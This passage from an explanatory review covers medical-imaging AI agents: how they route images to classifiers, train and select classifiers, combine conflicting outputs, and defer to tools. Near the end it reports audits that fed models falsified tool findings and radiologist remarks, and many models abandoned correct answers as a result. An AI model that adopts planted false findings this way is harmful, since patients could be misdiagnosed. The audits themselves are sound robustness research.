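Images have no column names, so the feature-extraction agent takes one image at random from the upload and gives it to MedGemma. MedGemma picks the type of scan, such as "colon colonoscopy scan", from a list in the model database and then names the most likely disease. If MedGemma's confidence is too low, the agent stops or tries another random image. The matching agent uses the scan type and disease to select a network. For a colonoscopy image with a suspected polyp, it selects a network that draws a box around the polyp and labels it hyperplastic or adenomatous.

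Naming the disease is itself classification, and it happens before the classifier runs. Vassef, Shimgekar and colleagues (2025) call it "essentially an image-based diagnosis step" in *Route-and-Execute*, a follow-up from the same group. This is in tension with the reason for delegating, since the choice of specialised network depends on a general model's diagnosis.

In *Route-and-Execute*, MedGemma names the scan, then the main finding, and finally picks a model from a list of descriptions. The software hides the image during the last step, so the choice depends entirely on MedGemma's earlier answers, and a mistake in those is hard to undo. MedGemma can also answer "Normal" when asked for a finding, which may end the process without any classifier examining the image. In that case, the whole system's sensitivity is the router's sensitivity multiplied by the classifier's. If the router passes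 on 90 of every 100 adenomas and the classifier recognises 93% of those, the system finds about 84 of the 100, even though the classifier's published sensitivity would still be 93%.

Routing also limits the possible answers. A network with two classes, "hyperplastic" and "adenomatous", can only output one of those labels, even if the growth is something else.

Vassef and colleagues do not report how often the router chooses the right model, but they do report how well MedGemma distinguishes types of polyp without further training. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 81% for a specialised network and 79% for MedGemma after training on polyp images. Even 61% may overstate its ability, because its average F1 score over the classes was only 38%. The F1 score combines sensitivity for a class with the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct. With two classes, a model that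 gave every polyp the same label would get almost exactly these accuracy and F1 scores if that label were right for 61% of the images. These figures don't measure routing errors, since recognising that an image contains a polyp is much easier than naming its type, but they do suggest caution wherever the choice of network depends on a fine distinction.

The router's choices also depend on its settings. MedGemma tended to name a disease or a model when "Normal" or "None" would have been safer, so Vassef and colleagues had the software consider MedGemma's two most probable answers at each step and use a cutoff to decide which one went forward. For one ultrasound image of a kidney, both candidate diseases were wrong. With a cutoff of 0.30 at the disease step, "liver cancer" went forward, no model matched it, and the process stopped safely. With a cutoff of 0.10, the other candidate went forward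 and the router selected an unsuitable model. The group chose its cutoffs by testing a range of images and says other clinical settings may need different ones.

A hospital can avoid much of this risk by using facts it already has to choose the model. The equipment usually records what kind of scan it produced, and the doctor who requests an analysis knows what question it should answer. In the invented polyp case, the doctor has already found the polyp, so the agent doesn't need to guess that there is one. Inferring the disease from the image makes more sense for large, poorly documented uploads.

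### Raw image files

Large uploads pose other problems because the images, labels and notes may be in different files and formats. *Solve the Missing First Step* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can organise such data, using 1,939 tasks built from 100 public medical data sets. Nine models, working as agents that could open files and run code, each received a raw folder and had to produce a standard image and a structured record of what it showed, including the type of scan, the labels and the source file.

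The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 48.6% of the tasks, and the other eight completed between 21.5% and 33.8%. Most of the failures would be hard to spot from the format alone, because between 80% and 88% of the required checks on the records' structure passed, even though the contents were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took one sample from the wrong file, and GPT-5.2-Codex recorded a task about outlining melanomas as a classification task. An agent later in the chain would accept such a record.

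The pass mark was fairly lenient, requiring a content score of only 0.5 out of 1, the right source file and a mostly valid structure. When Chen and colleagues raised the content requirement to 0.6, the average success rate across the nine models fell from 30% to 20%. Having Gemini produce several complete versions and keeping the best one raised its success rate to 63.5%, so extra checking solves part of the problem.

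The ranking and the exact percentages call for some caution. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to draft the answer key, which six people then checked, and this may have favoured that model. Several of the companies have since released stronger models. The folders also came from research archives, which vary more than the output of one hospital's scanners. A single image sent straight from a colonoscope needs almost none of this work.

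### Training a new classifier on the uploaded data

Once the framework of Shimgekar and colleagues has a model and a set of matched columns, a preprocessing agent recommends how to prepare each column and another agent carries out the steps. Each image network has its own fixed preparation steps. For tables, the agent first uses simple rules to label each column as binary, categorical, numerical or text. A column counts as numerical only if the number of different values exceeds 80% of the number of rows. Taken literally, this rule would make the agent mislabel age as categorical or text, since a thousand patients can't have 800 different ages in whole years. Users can choose the steps for small files, but above a size limit (50 MB in the example) the framework chooses them automatically.

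Preparation can also hide or preserve the error in the glucose example. A common step is to subtract a column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the agent calculates both from the uploaded table, this removes the difference between mmol/L and mg/dL. It also removes any real difference between the hospitals, so a clinic full of diabetic patients would look average. If the agent uses the mean and standard deviation from the classifier's original training data, it keeps both the real differences and the unit error.

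The inference agent then produces the result. For an image, it runs a stored network. For a table, it trains a new model on the uploaded data, even though the matching agent has supposedly just selected one. A validated classifier is fixed, and somebody has measured its error rate on other patients, but the newly trained model can be tested only on patients from the same upload. If the hospital adds fifty patients and runs the agent again, it gets a different classifier.

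The two acts also fail in different ways. A classifier trained on the European hospital's table would learn from glucose in mmol/L and use it correctly on similar data, but it would misinterpret American data recorded in mg/dL. Training also requires known outcomes. The database entry for anxiety lists "anxiety" as both a required column and the outcome to predict, so a table of new patients whose anxiety hasn't been assessed would, strictly speaking, fail to match.

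*Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery*, by Gaudio, Bliss and colleagues (2026), measured how well language models build classifiers unaided. Cell-free RNA consists of fragments of genetic material that cells release into the blood. The researchers gave each model a table of gene counts with the diagnoses for 70% of the patients, asked it to build a classifier, and had it label the remaining 30%. For each of three diagnostic problems, they repeated this 50 times with a prompt that left out all medical context and 50 times with a prompt that explained the disease.

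The table gives average accuracy without medical context. The standard method is a statistical pipeline that selects genes and fits a simple model. The column for the larger group shows the approximate accuracy of a classifier that gives every patient the more common diagnosis.

| Diagnostic problem | Patients | Larger group | Standard method | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
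| Kawasaki disease or MIS-C (two inflammatory diseases of children) | 165 | 70% | 86.7% | 84.8% | significantly below o3 |
| Tuberculosis or another cause of cough | 251 | 57% | 82.6% | 77.6% | 51.6% |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome or healthy | 168 | 55% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 50.0% |

OpenAI's o3 came close to the standard method on the childhood diseases but did clearly worse on tuberculosis. Their tie on chronic fatigue syndrome means little, because neither did much better than always choosing the larger group. Claude Opus 4 did worse than always choosing the larger group on two of the problems. The researchers dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro because it stalled or crashed so often. Explaining the disease in the prompt made no significant difference, which suggests that o3's results came from competent programming, with little help from medical knowledge.

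These three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The models also returned only a label for each patient, with no score, so Gaudio and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC. A hospital given only labels could not choose an operating threshold or check calibration, even if the labels were more accurate.

More elaborate agent designs have done better. *DoctorAgents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between several agents, all running on GPT-5. One analyses the data and suggests an approach, one writes the program, and one repairs it if it crashes. Others criticise the result, revise the code and record which changes helped. A specialised version has separate agents for preparing the data and developing the model, and goes through up to 15 rounds of revision.

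The group tested the system on three prediction tasks from intensive care and one on whether patients with rheumatoid arthritis would respond to a drug. The scores below are for patients whose data the agents had not used during development. The intensive-care tasks use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged patients who are true cases as the threshold changes. Random guessing would score the same as the share of patients with the outcome. The arthritis task uses AUROC.

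| Task | Patients | Chance | Best competing method | DoctorAgents, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 4,763 | 0.13 | 0.509 ± 0.034 | 0.520 ± 0.076 |
| Readmission within seven days | 6,891 | 0.09 | 0.192 ± 0.044 | 0.212 ± 0.047 |
| Stay longer than three days | 7,975 | 0.39 | 0.692 ± 0.024 | 0.704 ± 0.019 |
| Response to arthritis drug | 105 | 0.50 | 0.564 ± 0.121 | 0.577 ± 0.088 |

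The specialised version had the highest average on all four tasks, but each lead was smaller than the variation between test groups (the figure after ±). TabPFN, a ready-made neural network for small tables, came closest on predicting deaths. It scored within 0.011 of the specialised version, even though the researchers gave it only the latest value of each measurement and the agents could use the whole history. The unspecialised version of DoctorAgents scored below TabPFN on deaths and drug response. On this evidence, agents can build classifiers about as good as the best alternatives for small clinical data sets, with less human work. Every method's arthritis result is too close to chance to be useful to a doctor.

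Wang and colleagues also examined which inputs the new classifiers relied on. The most influential input for readmission was the number of times staff or monitors recorded the patient's heart rate in the six hours before discharge. GPT-5.4 rated most of the agents' constructed inputs as medically reasonable, but no clinicians graded them. A count of heart-rate readings may well predict readmission at the hospital that supplied the data, where staff watch patients more closely when they are worried about them. But an identical patient could get a different score in a unit whose monitors record heart rate at a different interval.

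## Choosing among several classifiers

When several models fit the uploaded data, a language model in the framework of Shimgekar and colleagues chooses one by reading their written descriptions. Descriptions are a weak basis for choosing because two networks with similar descriptions can fail on different patients. Suppose a hospital has two polyp classifiers, each wrong on 20 of every 100 polyps. If both are wrong on the same 20, the agent's choice doesn't matter. If they are never wrong on the same polyp, an agent that always picked the right classifier would make no mistakes, while one that always used the same classifier would make 20.

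In *Picking the Right Specialist*, Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) found large differences among 17 networks that detect diseases on chest X-rays. The network with the highest accuracy on both test collections (84% and 76%) had an average sensitivity of only 14% and 7%, because it rarely reported any disease. Another had a sensitivity of 65% but an accuracy of 20% on one collection, because it reported disease almost everywhere.

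The group states the agent's task as choosing the network *j* with the smallest expected loss:

E[*c_j*(*x*, *y*) | *x*, *q*]

Here *x* is the image, *q* is the question and *y* is the correct answer, which nobody knows yet. The penalty *c_j* is 0 if network *j* answers correctly and 1 if it doesn't, so the rule picks the network most likely to be right about this image. Always using the network with the best overall record would ignore *x* and *q*. Because every error has a penalty of 1, a missed adenoma counts the same as a false alarm. A hospital could set a higher penalty for missed adenomas, and the rule might then pick a different network.

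Researchers often estimate how much selection could improve using an "oracle", which counts a case as solved if at least one candidate was right. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, use the gap between the best single network and the oracle as their main argument for choosing case by case. But an oracle can make useless candidates look valuable. If six classifiers each answered a yes-or-no question by its own coin flip, at least one would be right 98% of the time, and no selector could tell which.

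The same problem affects the best-known result for MedOrch, the agent framework described earlier. He and colleagues report 93.3% accuracy at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, but they counted a case as correct if any of five attempts was correct. A single attempt was correct 88.7% of the time, slightly below the best competing method at 89.1%, and a majority vote over the five attempts reached 89.9%.

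### Predicting which network will be right

ToolSelect, which Saha and colleagues published in February 2026, is a separate neural network that an agent calls to choose a classifier. It uses an attentive neural process, a network that makes predictions about a new case from a small set of examples, giving most weight to the ones that resemble it.

For each candidate classifier, the developers store between 16 and 64 reference X-rays, together with the correct answers and the candidate's own predictions. The selection then has four steps:

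1. Two encoders turn the new X-ray and the question into a list of numbers.
2. ToolSelect compares this list with each reference X-ray and uses the softmax function to turn the similarities into weights.
3. It takes the weighted average of the reference examples, which summarises how the candidate performed on similar images. If the candidate misread the two most similar X-rays, those failures dominate the summary.
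4. A small network combines the summary with the new case and the candidate's prediction for it, and produces a score. A second softmax turns the candidates' scores into selection probabilities, and the agent uses the candidate with the highest one.

ToolSelect leaves out any candidate that doesn't cover the disease in question. Since step 4 needs each candidate's prediction for the new image, the agent apparently has to run all of them before choosing. That weakens one advantage Saha and colleagues mention, that selection could save computing time.

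Training needs images with known answers. The developers cannot minimise the number of wrong choices directly, because a small adjustment to the selector usually leaves its choice unchanged and so gives the training nothing to follow. They minimise a smoother quantity instead. For two candidates, A and B, with selection probabilities *π*_A and *π*_B, it is

loss = −*c*_B log *π*_A − *c*_A log *π*_B

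If A is right and B is wrong, the loss is −log *π*_A, which falls from 1.20 to 0.11 as *π*_A rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If both are right, the loss is zero whatever the selector does, so the selector learns only from cases where at least one candidate is wrong. The classifiers stay fixed during training.

Saha and colleagues compared ToolSelect with ten other selection methods, most of which other researchers had designed for choosing between language models. The table gives percentages.

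| Task and measure | Random choice | Best single model | Best other selector | ToolSelect | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases, Open-I X-rays (F1) | 9.5 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| Diseases, VinDr-CXR X-rays (F1) | 20.8 | 24.8 | 24.4 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Written reports (agreement with the radiologist's findings) | 11.7 | 16.3 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 27.7 |
| Locating a finding (overlap with the expert's box) | 32.4 | 40.7 | 45.9 | 50.1 | 56.2 |
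| Multiple-choice questions (accuracy) | 46.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 72.0 | 96.5 |

ToolSelect came first on every task, but its gain in disease detection is probably smaller than it looks. The selector was trained on X-rays from the same two collections as the test images, whereas the single networks were not adapted to those collections. Some of them may have done badly only because their thresholds were wrong for these patients.

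The study's AUROCs are also puzzling, because all except the oracle's are below 0.5, which would mean that the scores rank patients worse than chance. The averaging may be the cause. The oracle's sensitivities, 61.11% and 66.67%, equal 11/18 and 12/18, which would fit an average over 18 diseases that counted the six or seven absent from the test images as zero. If so, ToolSelect's corrected AUROC would be about 0.74 on Open-I and 0.75 on VinDr-CXR, compared with 0.67 and 0.72 for the best single network.

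That lead is much smaller than the lead in F1. One possible reason is that ToolSelect takes scores from different networks for different patients, and a 0.6 from one network may mean the same as a 0.8 from another. If so, a hospital could use the labels but could not apply a single operating threshold to the scores.

### Learning from conflicting answers

Another method, from February 2026, trains the agent itself. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their agent is a 7-billion-parameter language model that accepts images. Its two tools, MedGemma and Lingshu, are medical language models that answer questions about X-rays. Neither is a classifier with fixed classes, so the results apply only indirectly to a pair of polyp networks.

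The agent attempts each training question several times. Its instructions tell it to pick one of the tools at random whenever their answers conflict, so different attempts adopt different answers. An attempt earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0.1 for each of two formatting rules it follows. The training then compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

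Suppose two attempts adopt MedGemma's correct answer and earn 1.2 points each, while two adopt Lingshu's wrong answer and earn 0.2 each. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the agent more likely to produce responses like the correct ones and less likely to produce responses like the wrong ones. Over many questions, the agent can learn which tool does better on which kind of question and image.

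Huai and colleagues used 618 multiple-choice questions, training the agent on two thirds of them and testing it on the remaining third, in rotation. It answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. An untrained agent using the MedRAX method with the same language model and tools scored 69.6%.

When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, the trained agent chose the right answer 63.8% of the time and the untrained MedRAX version 57.5%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 174 such questions, with 111 correct choices for the trained agent and 100 for the MedRAX version. By the same arithmetic, always adopting Lingshu's answer would have given 98 correct choices, and tossing a coin about 87. On the largest of the three subsets, the trained agent was ahead of the MedRAX version by a single question. The agent learned something about when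 to prefer each tool, but it still chose wrongly in more than a third of the conflicts.

Gan and colleagues used similar training with six chest X-ray networks and a more informative reward. Their agent gives a probability *p* that the disease is present and earns 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. An overconfident wrong answer therefore earns less than a cautious wrong one. The agent earns a further 0.1 when it is right and most of the networks it called are wrong, and loses 0.1 when it is wrong and most of them are right. The group also showed it extra cases where the networks disagreed.

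Across six test collections, the agent had an average accuracy of 0.822, compared with 0.747 for the best single network and 0.734 for choosing the best network for each disease. A network's accuracy on some collections can be a poor guide to its accuracy on others. CheXagent's was about 0.8 on the two collections that supplied the agent's training data, but about 0.5 on three of the other four. A hospital may not need many networks to choose from, since on three of the collections an agent limited to three networks averaged 0.776 and one with all six averaged 0.778.

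Both of these methods need questions with known answers. *EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent a memory of earlier cases. After each case, the language model grades every tool call on five criteria, and the agent looks up the grades from similar questions before it chooses a tool for a new one. The paper reports consistent gains over MedRAX with three language models. However, one of the criteria is whether the tool's output agrees with the agent's final answer. If that answer was wrong, a classifier that correctly contradicted it gets a lower grade, and the agent becomes less likely to call it next time. The agent also searches for similar cases by comparing only the questions, not the images.

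Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, object that learned trust applies to a tool as a whole and not to each output. In their system, a separate model compares each output with the patient's image and decides which outputs the answering model receives. In screening for glaucoma, an eye disease, this gave a balanced accuracy of 0.730, compared with 0.627 for passing on every output and 0.637 for passing on the same number at random. The improvement therefore came from choosing the right outputs, not just from passing on fewer. The method depends on tools that show their evidence, such as an outline drawn on the image. A polyp classifier that returns only "hyperplastic, 0.62" gives the separate model much less to check.

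### Two polyp classifiers that disagree

Suppose the agent in the invented case calls both of its polyp classifiers. Classifier A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and it labels the 4 mm polyp an adenoma. Classifier B has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and it labels the polyp hyperplastic. At this hospital, half of such polyps are adenomas, so the odds of an adenoma are even before either result.

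A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a result occurs with adenomas than with harmless polyps. Classifier A gives the label "adenoma" to 90% of adenomas and 20% of harmless polyps, a ratio of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Classifier B gives the label "hyperplastic" to 30% of adenomas and 95% of harmless polyps, a ratio of 0.30/0.95 = 0.316. If the two make their errors independently, the agent can multiply the ratios:

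odds of adenoma = 1 × 4.5 × 0.316 = 1.42

probability of adenoma = 1.42 / (1 + 1.42) = 0.59

A vote cannot produce this answer, because with one label on each side the result depends on an arbitrary rule for ties. In a study by Gan and colleagues, a majority vote among six networks had an average accuracy of 0.776 when ties counted as "no disease" and 0.709 when they counted as "disease".

A third classifier would break the tie, but not necessarily correctly. Suppose classifier C is barely better than chance, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55, and labels the polyp hyperplastic. A vote that gives C as much weight as A now favours "hyperplastic" two to one, yet the probability of an adenoma has only fallen to 0.54.

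Voting also doesn't account for how common adenomas are. In the Danish study of GI Genius, 115 of the 184 small polyps in the table were adenomas. At that rate, the same two labels give a 0.70 probability of adenoma. If only 30% of small polyps were adenomas, the probability would be 0.38. In all three cases, the doctor should remove the polyp and send it to a pathologist, because the American standard for leaving small polyps in place allows at most one adenoma in ten.

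The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful when developers train their classifiers on the same images. In the pool that Saha and colleagues assembled, seven of the 17 disease networks were trained on the same collection, ChestX-ray14. Their accuracies on the Open-I test were all between 77.9% and 78.3%. A vote among the 17 might therefore count what is effectively one result seven times, although neither fact proves that the seven networks failed on the same patients.

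Suppose the errors in the polyp calculation overlap as much as possible. Classifier B then misses every adenoma that A misses, and A mislabels every harmless polyp that B mislabels. The table compares the probability of an adenoma under the two assumptions, again starting from even odds.

| Label from A | Label from B | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| adenoma | adenoma | 98.4% | 93.3% |
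| adenoma | hyperplastic | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| hyperplastic | adenoma | 63.6% | never occurs |
| hyperplastic | hyperplastic | 3.8% | 11.1% |

In the invented case, overlap between the classifiers' errors hardly changes the result when they disagree, but it matters much more when they agree. If both label a polyp hyperplastic and their errors are independent, the risk of an adenoma is 3.8%, well within the American standard. With the greatest overlap, the risk is 11.1%, which fails the standard. An agent that treats agreement as confirmation will therefore be too confident when no visible conflict prompts the doctor to look again.

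A hospital can avoid assuming independence by running both classifiers on polyps that pathologists have already examined and counting how many were adenomas for each pair of labels. The counts need to come from its own patients, because a combination that works on one set of data may do much worse on another. When Gan and colleagues combined their six networks with a fixed statistical formula (logistic regression), accuracy was 0.784 on one of their training collections and 0.459 on a collection of pneumonia X-rays from elsewhere.

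### Dividing the work between agents and tools

Developers also have to decide how much of the case to give the language model. In TissueLab, the pathology and radiology system described earlier, the language model plans the steps, writes code and calls the tools but never processes the raw image. Specialised networks do that on local computers and store their results in a shared file. This lets the system handle very large images. On 321 slides of lymph nodes from patients with colon cancer, TissueLab counted the nodes containing cancer correctly 92% of the time. GPT-5 was correct 56% of the time, although it worked from reduced images because it could not accept full slides. However, TissueLab's language model cannot detect when a network has outlined the wrong tissue. The system displays the intermediate images so that a clinician can check and correct them.

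TissueLab also relies on clinicians to choose among classifiers. It ranks the candidates for a task and runs the top one. If a clinician rejects the result, it tries another candidate and updates the ranking for future cases. Li and colleagues report that this raised the average AUROC for 14 chest conditions from 0.70 to 0.83. However, each figure has a citation to a different earlier work, so the gain may largely come from replacing one existing model with a better one. The ranking is also based on the clinician's opinion, not a confirmed diagnosis, so a clinician who rejects a correct result lowers a good classifier's rank.

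*Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (Erdur, Scholz and colleagues, April 2026) compared three ways of organising the same 24 tools for brain MRI. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the other two, three specialised agents shared the work of preparing the scans, outlining tumours and analysing the results. They cooperated either through "handoffs", where each agent passed the whole case and its history to the next, or as "agents as tools", where one agent called another with a structured request and received a structured reply.

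The hardest task was deciding, by standard criteria, whether a brain tumour had grown, shrunk or stayed the same after treatment. The table shows accuracy on 30 patients.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Handoffs | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.767 |
| Agents as tools | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.700 |

Using agents as tools was the worst arrangement with all three language models. Erdur and colleagues attribute its generally weaker results to poor communication, which led agents to repeat steps such as removing the skull from the image. This repetition altered the scan and spoiled the tumour outlines. Handoffs and a single agent differed by at most one patient in 30, so the study gives little reason to prefer handoffs on results. Handoffs did use less text and therefore cost less, because each agent read only the descriptions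 of its own tools.

In this study, the neural networks only outlined the tumours, and the language model assigned the final class by applying the written criteria. All the arrangements of agents made the same mistake on one patient who had no measurable tumour on two consecutive scans, calling this a complete response to treatment when the experts had recorded stable disease. Arranging the agents well also could not make up for poor tools. In one set of tests, the best arrangement chose exactly the right tools in 64 cases but still gave at least one wrong answer in 17 of them.

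In MedOrch, developers add a classifier by describing it in a registry that the language model reads, with no retraining. ToolSelect's design should also allow additions without retraining if developers supply a set of reference cases. Adding a tool to the agent of Huai and colleagues would probably require more training, because its preferences are stored in the language model. MedOrch's method is the easiest, but it requires no evidence of how the classifier performs on the hospital's patients.

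The groups behind these systems tested them on stored data, not in routine patient care. ToolSelect's candidates were either public research models or networks that its developers had trained. Gan and colleagues say their agent still needs prospective testing with human oversight, and Li and colleagues say TissueLab needs technical validation, regulatory compliance and connections to existing hospital systems before routine use.

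A hospital would have to validate the selector together with the classifiers, even if regulators had cleared each classifier separately. The selector sends each classifier a particular subset of patients, and the classifier's published sensitivity and specificity may not hold for that subset.

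## What the agent does when a classifier is wrong

Careful selection makes a correct label more likely, but some labels will still be wrong. In the invented case, the classifier returned "hyperplastic" for an adenoma, and the agent based its note on that label. A more sceptical agent might have caught the mistake, but it might also have rejected correct labels for other patients. Whether scepticism helps overall depends on how well the agent can tell correct labels from wrong ones.

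### Deference, override and error

An agent defers to a classifier when it adopts the classifier's answer in place of its own, and overrides the classifier when it gives its own answer instead. To tell which has happened, researchers need to know what the agent would have answered alone, so they usually ask for its answer before it sees the classifier's output.

The terms for the resulting errors come from research on people. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. It leads to commission errors, in which someone gives up a correct answer because of a wrong automated one, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem that the automation did not flag.

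The agent would have made a commission error if it had first read the image as an adenoma and then switched to "hyperplastic". In the invented case, however, it never formed its own view of the image. Its failure is closer to an omission, because the classifier flagged no problem and the agent did not look for one.

People can also rely on automation too little, often after false alarms. The standard terms are "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies both ideas to language models that check software for security flaws.

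An agent may adopt a correct label without recognising that it is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines reliance as appropriate when the user can distinguish correct from incorrect advice and acts on the distinction. A user who merely complies adopts the output whatever it is. Appropriate reliance and mere compliance look the same whenever the classifier is right, so a test has to include wrong outputs as well as right ones.

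### When deference raises accuracy

A simple model shows how much depends on this distinction. Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose that the agent and the classifier make their errors independently. Four numbers describe the system:

- *a* is the agent's accuracy without the classifier.
- *c* is the classifier's accuracy.
- *g* is the chance that the agent adopts the classifier's right answer when its own was wrong.
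- *d* is the chance that the agent drops its own right answer when the classifier is wrong.

Studies of people use the same two rates under other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines "relative AI reliance", which corresponds to *g*, and "relative self-reliance", which corresponds to 1 − *d*.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 questions if the agent alone is right 75% of the time and the classifier 90%.

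| Agent alone | Classifier | Questions | Share with a right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 675 | all |
| right | wrong | 75 | 1 − *d* |
| wrong | right | 225 | *g* |
| wrong | wrong | 25 | none |

Adding up the right answers gives

final accuracy = *ac* + *a*(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*) + *c*(1 − *a*)*g*

which simplifies to

final accuracy = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)*g* − (1 − *c*)*ad*

The agent's final accuracy is its accuracy without the classifier, plus the gain from the corrections it accepts, minus the loss from its commission errors. With *a* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.90, different agents would perform as follows.

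| Agent's behaviour | *g* | *d* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts every output | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Nearly always keeps its own answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.765 |
| Usually tells right outputs from wrong ones | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.915 |
| Always tells them apart | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |

If the agent is equally likely to adopt right and wrong outputs, *g* equals *d* and the formula reduces to *a* + *g*(*c* − *a*). The final accuracy then lies between the agent's and the classifier's. To improve on the classifier, the agent's overrides must correct more errors than they introduce. In this example, the classifier is right in 225 of the 300 disagreements, so the agent must be more than three times as likely to keep its own answer when the classifier is wrong as when it is right. An agent with *g* = 0.8 achieves this only if *d* is below 0.4.

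A more accurate classifier is harder for the agent to improve on by overriding it. If the classifier were right 98% of the time, an agent with *g* = 0.8 would reach at most 94.6%, even if it never made a commission error. Overrides also have less to gain when the agent and the classifier make errors on the same images. If the agent got every image wrong that the classifier got wrong, no override could help.

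An agent therefore does best to adopt every label when it has good reason to think the classifier is more accurate and has no other evidence. Some developers build in this compliance. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of AI for middle-ear disease, describes a system in which a language model explains a network's output without overriding it, so *g* and *d* are both 1 by design. Because such an agent always agrees with the classifier, a clinician who treats its agreement as a second opinion will be too confident in the label.

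### An audit with falsified findings

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) measured commission errors on medical images in August 2026. They drew 20 yes-or-no questions at random from VQA-RAD, a public collection of questions about radiology images, and put them to four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model first answered from the image alone. The researchers then gave it the opposite of the true finding and asked for a new answer, without warning it that findings might be false.

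The model either received the false finding as structured data from an image-analysis tool it could call, or had no such tool and read the finding in the message, quoted as a radiologist's remark. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that each model abandoned, and lists the models from least to most advanced, as ordered by Anthropic.

| Model | Accuracy from the image alone | Initially correct answers | Abandoned after the tool's finding | Abandoned after the radiologist's remark |
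|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The more advanced models look much safer when the tool returns a false finding. Better image reading can't explain this, because the models that made fewer commission errors were also less accurate from the image alone. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one, while Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 20. Much of Opus 5's resistance to false findings therefore came from ignoring the tool.

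An agent that neglects a correct tool leaves its own errors uncorrected, and the commission-error rate does not count these. Opus 5 was wrong on five of its 18 questions without help. Its answer depended on the tool in only two cases, so a correct tool could have corrected at most two of those five errors. *g* is therefore at most 0.4, while *d* is 0.08. Paired with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, an agent with these rates would be right about 82% of the time at best, less than the 90% it would reach by copying the classifier. Five questions are far too few for a reliable estimate of *g*, but a low *d* on its own is not evidence of good judgement.

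Sonnet 5, by contrast, appeared resistant because it called the tool on only 8 of its 15 eligible questions. Roy and colleagues counted the other seven as resistance, although the model never received the false finding on those questions. When it did receive the finding, it abandoned its correct answer on three of the eight questions (37.5%).

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested for both of these patterns with invented tool outputs in medicine, finance and three other fields. Of 19 models, 17 ignored the result in fewer than 6% of the tasks that required a tool. Failure to make a valid call was more common, at 12% to 29%. However, the tests treat the tool's output as correct even where it contradicts what a model is likely to have memorised. An agent that copied every output would score perfectly on those tasks, but it would abandon its correct answer whenever Roy and colleagues' tool returned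 a false finding. A hospital needs both kinds of test, because either one alone rewards an agent that makes no judgement.

The radiologist's remark overturned most correct answers in every model. Whenever the false tool output overturned a model's correct answer, the remark did too. In Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the remark overturned significantly more answers than the tool output did, after correction for multiple comparisons. Two rewordings of the remark still overturned at least 53.8% of correct answers in every model. Agents in hospitals read many reports and notes, so tests that falsify only tool outputs may make them look more robust than they are.

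Deferring to a radiologist may be reasonable, since a real one would usually be right. The audit never tested a correct remark from the radiologist, so it can't show whether the models would have benefited from good advice as readily as they accepted bad advice.

Roy and colleagues also caution against interpreting the result as respect for human authority. The tool's finding was structured data that the model had requested, while the remark was unrequested prose. Any of these differences could have affected the result. To separate their effects, researchers would need to present a machine's finding as prose and have a tool return a radiologist's finding.

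The study was a small pilot that stopped well short of its planned 251 questions. All four models came from one company and ran with different reasoning settings. The researchers produced the tool's false output by negating the known answer, rather than by running a real classifier. The direction of the results is more credible than any of the percentages.

### Who delivers the information

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made part of the missing comparison outside medicine in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altered what each tool returned. Plausible false results displaced correct answers 56% of the time for search, 27% for summaries and 34% for calculations. In a smaller test on search questions, four frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4,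 gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

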